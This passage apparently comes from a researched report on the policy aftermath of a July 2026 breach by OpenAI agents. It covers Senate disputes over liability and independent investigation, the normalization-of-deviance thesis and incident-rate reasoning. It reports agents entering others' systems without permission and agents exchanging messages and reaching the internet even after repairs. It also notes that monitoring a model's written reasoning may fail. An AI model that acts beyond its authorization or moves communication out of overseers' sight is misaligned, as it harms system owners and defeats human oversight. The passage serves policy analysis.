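Almost everyone wanted more disclosure and outside scrutiny. Companies promised it, and METR's president, Chris Painter, asked the Senate for it. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also wanted Congress to investigate (Toh, 2026, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*). But 98% of the experts who answered Schuett's 2023 survey already supported outside audits, so the incidents can't have created that agreement. More plausibly, they made it harder for companies to keep delaying audits.

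The first dispute is over who can compel a company to cooperate. The embedded evaluators work inside companies by invitation, but the September letter called for evaluation to be a legal duty. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" accord because companies could stop feeling bound.

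There was also no agreement on who should pay for the damage. Senator Josh Hawley summarized his position as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful. A legal group has sued OpenAI in California to bar its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

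Senators also disagreed about slowing down. Joni Ernst said China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

Experts disagree even about the technical remedy. OpenAI is putting much more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. Hobbhahn told senators that researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in a way humans couldn't fully understand. He said that training another model to interpret that reasoning would be "a very brittle solution". If he is right, a standard that relies on reading a model's reasoning could soon be out of date.

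### How the breach compares with earlier accidents

AI incidents are harder to count than the children thalidomide harmed, because the total depends on how hard investigators look and what they treat as one incident. The July breach could count as one attack or as 700 agents misbehaving. To calculate a rate, investigators also need to know how often agents behaved properly. If companies found 30,000 incidents, the rate would be one in 1,000 across 30 million agent runs, but one in 100,000 across 3 billion. Severe harm is even harder to estimate because there has been so little of it. The breach could still be a focusing event, since Three Mile Island changed how engineers worked despite having negligible health effects.

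In the United States, investigators independent of both the regulator and the industry look for the cause of an air crash, but nobody has that role for AI. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, and that everyone known to have examined the breach did so with OpenAI's consent. They wanted a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify. METR's proposal would let outsiders run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would test OpenAI's explanation directly by removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

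Earlier disasters had the most influence when specialists had a remedy ready. Some remedies were ready in July 2026. Brundage and colleagues had published their auditing scheme in January, and the FRONTIER Act, which called for audits and incident reports, had been in draft since early June. But METR didn't publish its proposal for investigating incidents until 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and its investigators started work on the breach the next day. This delay may help explain why OpenAI had so much influence over the terms of the investigation.

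### When nothing terrible happens

Repeated incidents might instead make people less careful. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply an idea that Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the erosion looked more acceptable. By the night before *Challenger*'s last launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe, when their managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

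Barkett and colleagues describe four ways this happens. Pressure to deliver makes caution look like an obstacle, and people take past success as proof of safety. Warnings don't get beyond one part of an organisation, and regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee. Barkett and colleagues find signs of all four in AI, including safety researchers who resigned over their employers' priorities and companies that set and enforce their own limits.

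They admit they have no "smoking gun". A company that keeps revising its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning. They suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety findings or competitors' releases, but they haven't yet done so. They also chose three disasters as their cases, which can't show how often the same habits end harmlessly. A review they cite found these habits in every industry it examined, including aviation, which is very safe, so the habits alone are a poor predictor of catastrophe.

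OpenAI's account of the summer contains some more direct evidence. In late May one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant this was. They repaired the system, testing resumed, and within days the agents were exchanging messages again. This closely resembles a case in which a warning fails to spread beyond one part of an organisation. OpenAI's later behaviour fits the theory less well, because the company delayed training runs after the breach and in September paused training of its most capable models.

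A long record of harmless incidents is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose companies find 30,000 incidents in a year and none causes severe harm. By the rule of three, the chance of severe harm per incident could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, another 30,000 incidents would include three severe ones on average. However many incidents there are, a year without severe harm is compatible with about three severe ones the next year if the total stays the same. The calculation assumes that next year's agents will be no more capable than this year's.

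Barkett and colleagues therefore want developers to produce new evidence of safety for each generation of models, whatever happened with the last. They also want evaluators whose funding and access don't depend on the companies they examine. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture meets neither requirement.

### Has anyone changed their mind?

No published survey appears to compare the same experts' answers to the same questions before and after July, so nobody has shown that expert opinion changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's two large surveys of 2026 both finished before the breach.

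Experts could also take the breach seriously and end up further apart, as in the earlier example of a concerned expert and a sceptic. This can happen even if they agree about what the evidence means. If both think the breach doubles the odds of losing control of advanced AI, an expert who started at 20% moves to 33%, while one who started at 1% moves to about 2%.

METR's November study of Anthropic may have changed more minds than the breach did. Zvi reports that it led many people to expect faster progress. METR's team had not expected AI to speed up research substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had helped investigate the breach, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while the study's central estimate was close to 2 times. These are anecdotes from a writer who was already alarmed, and they concern the speed of progress rather than its safety.

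The institute could test the effect of the incidents by repeating its May and June questions to the same panel. New models have appeared since then and may also have changed the panel's answers, so the institute would need to compare answers about loss of control with answers about a topic unrelated to the breach, such as jobs.
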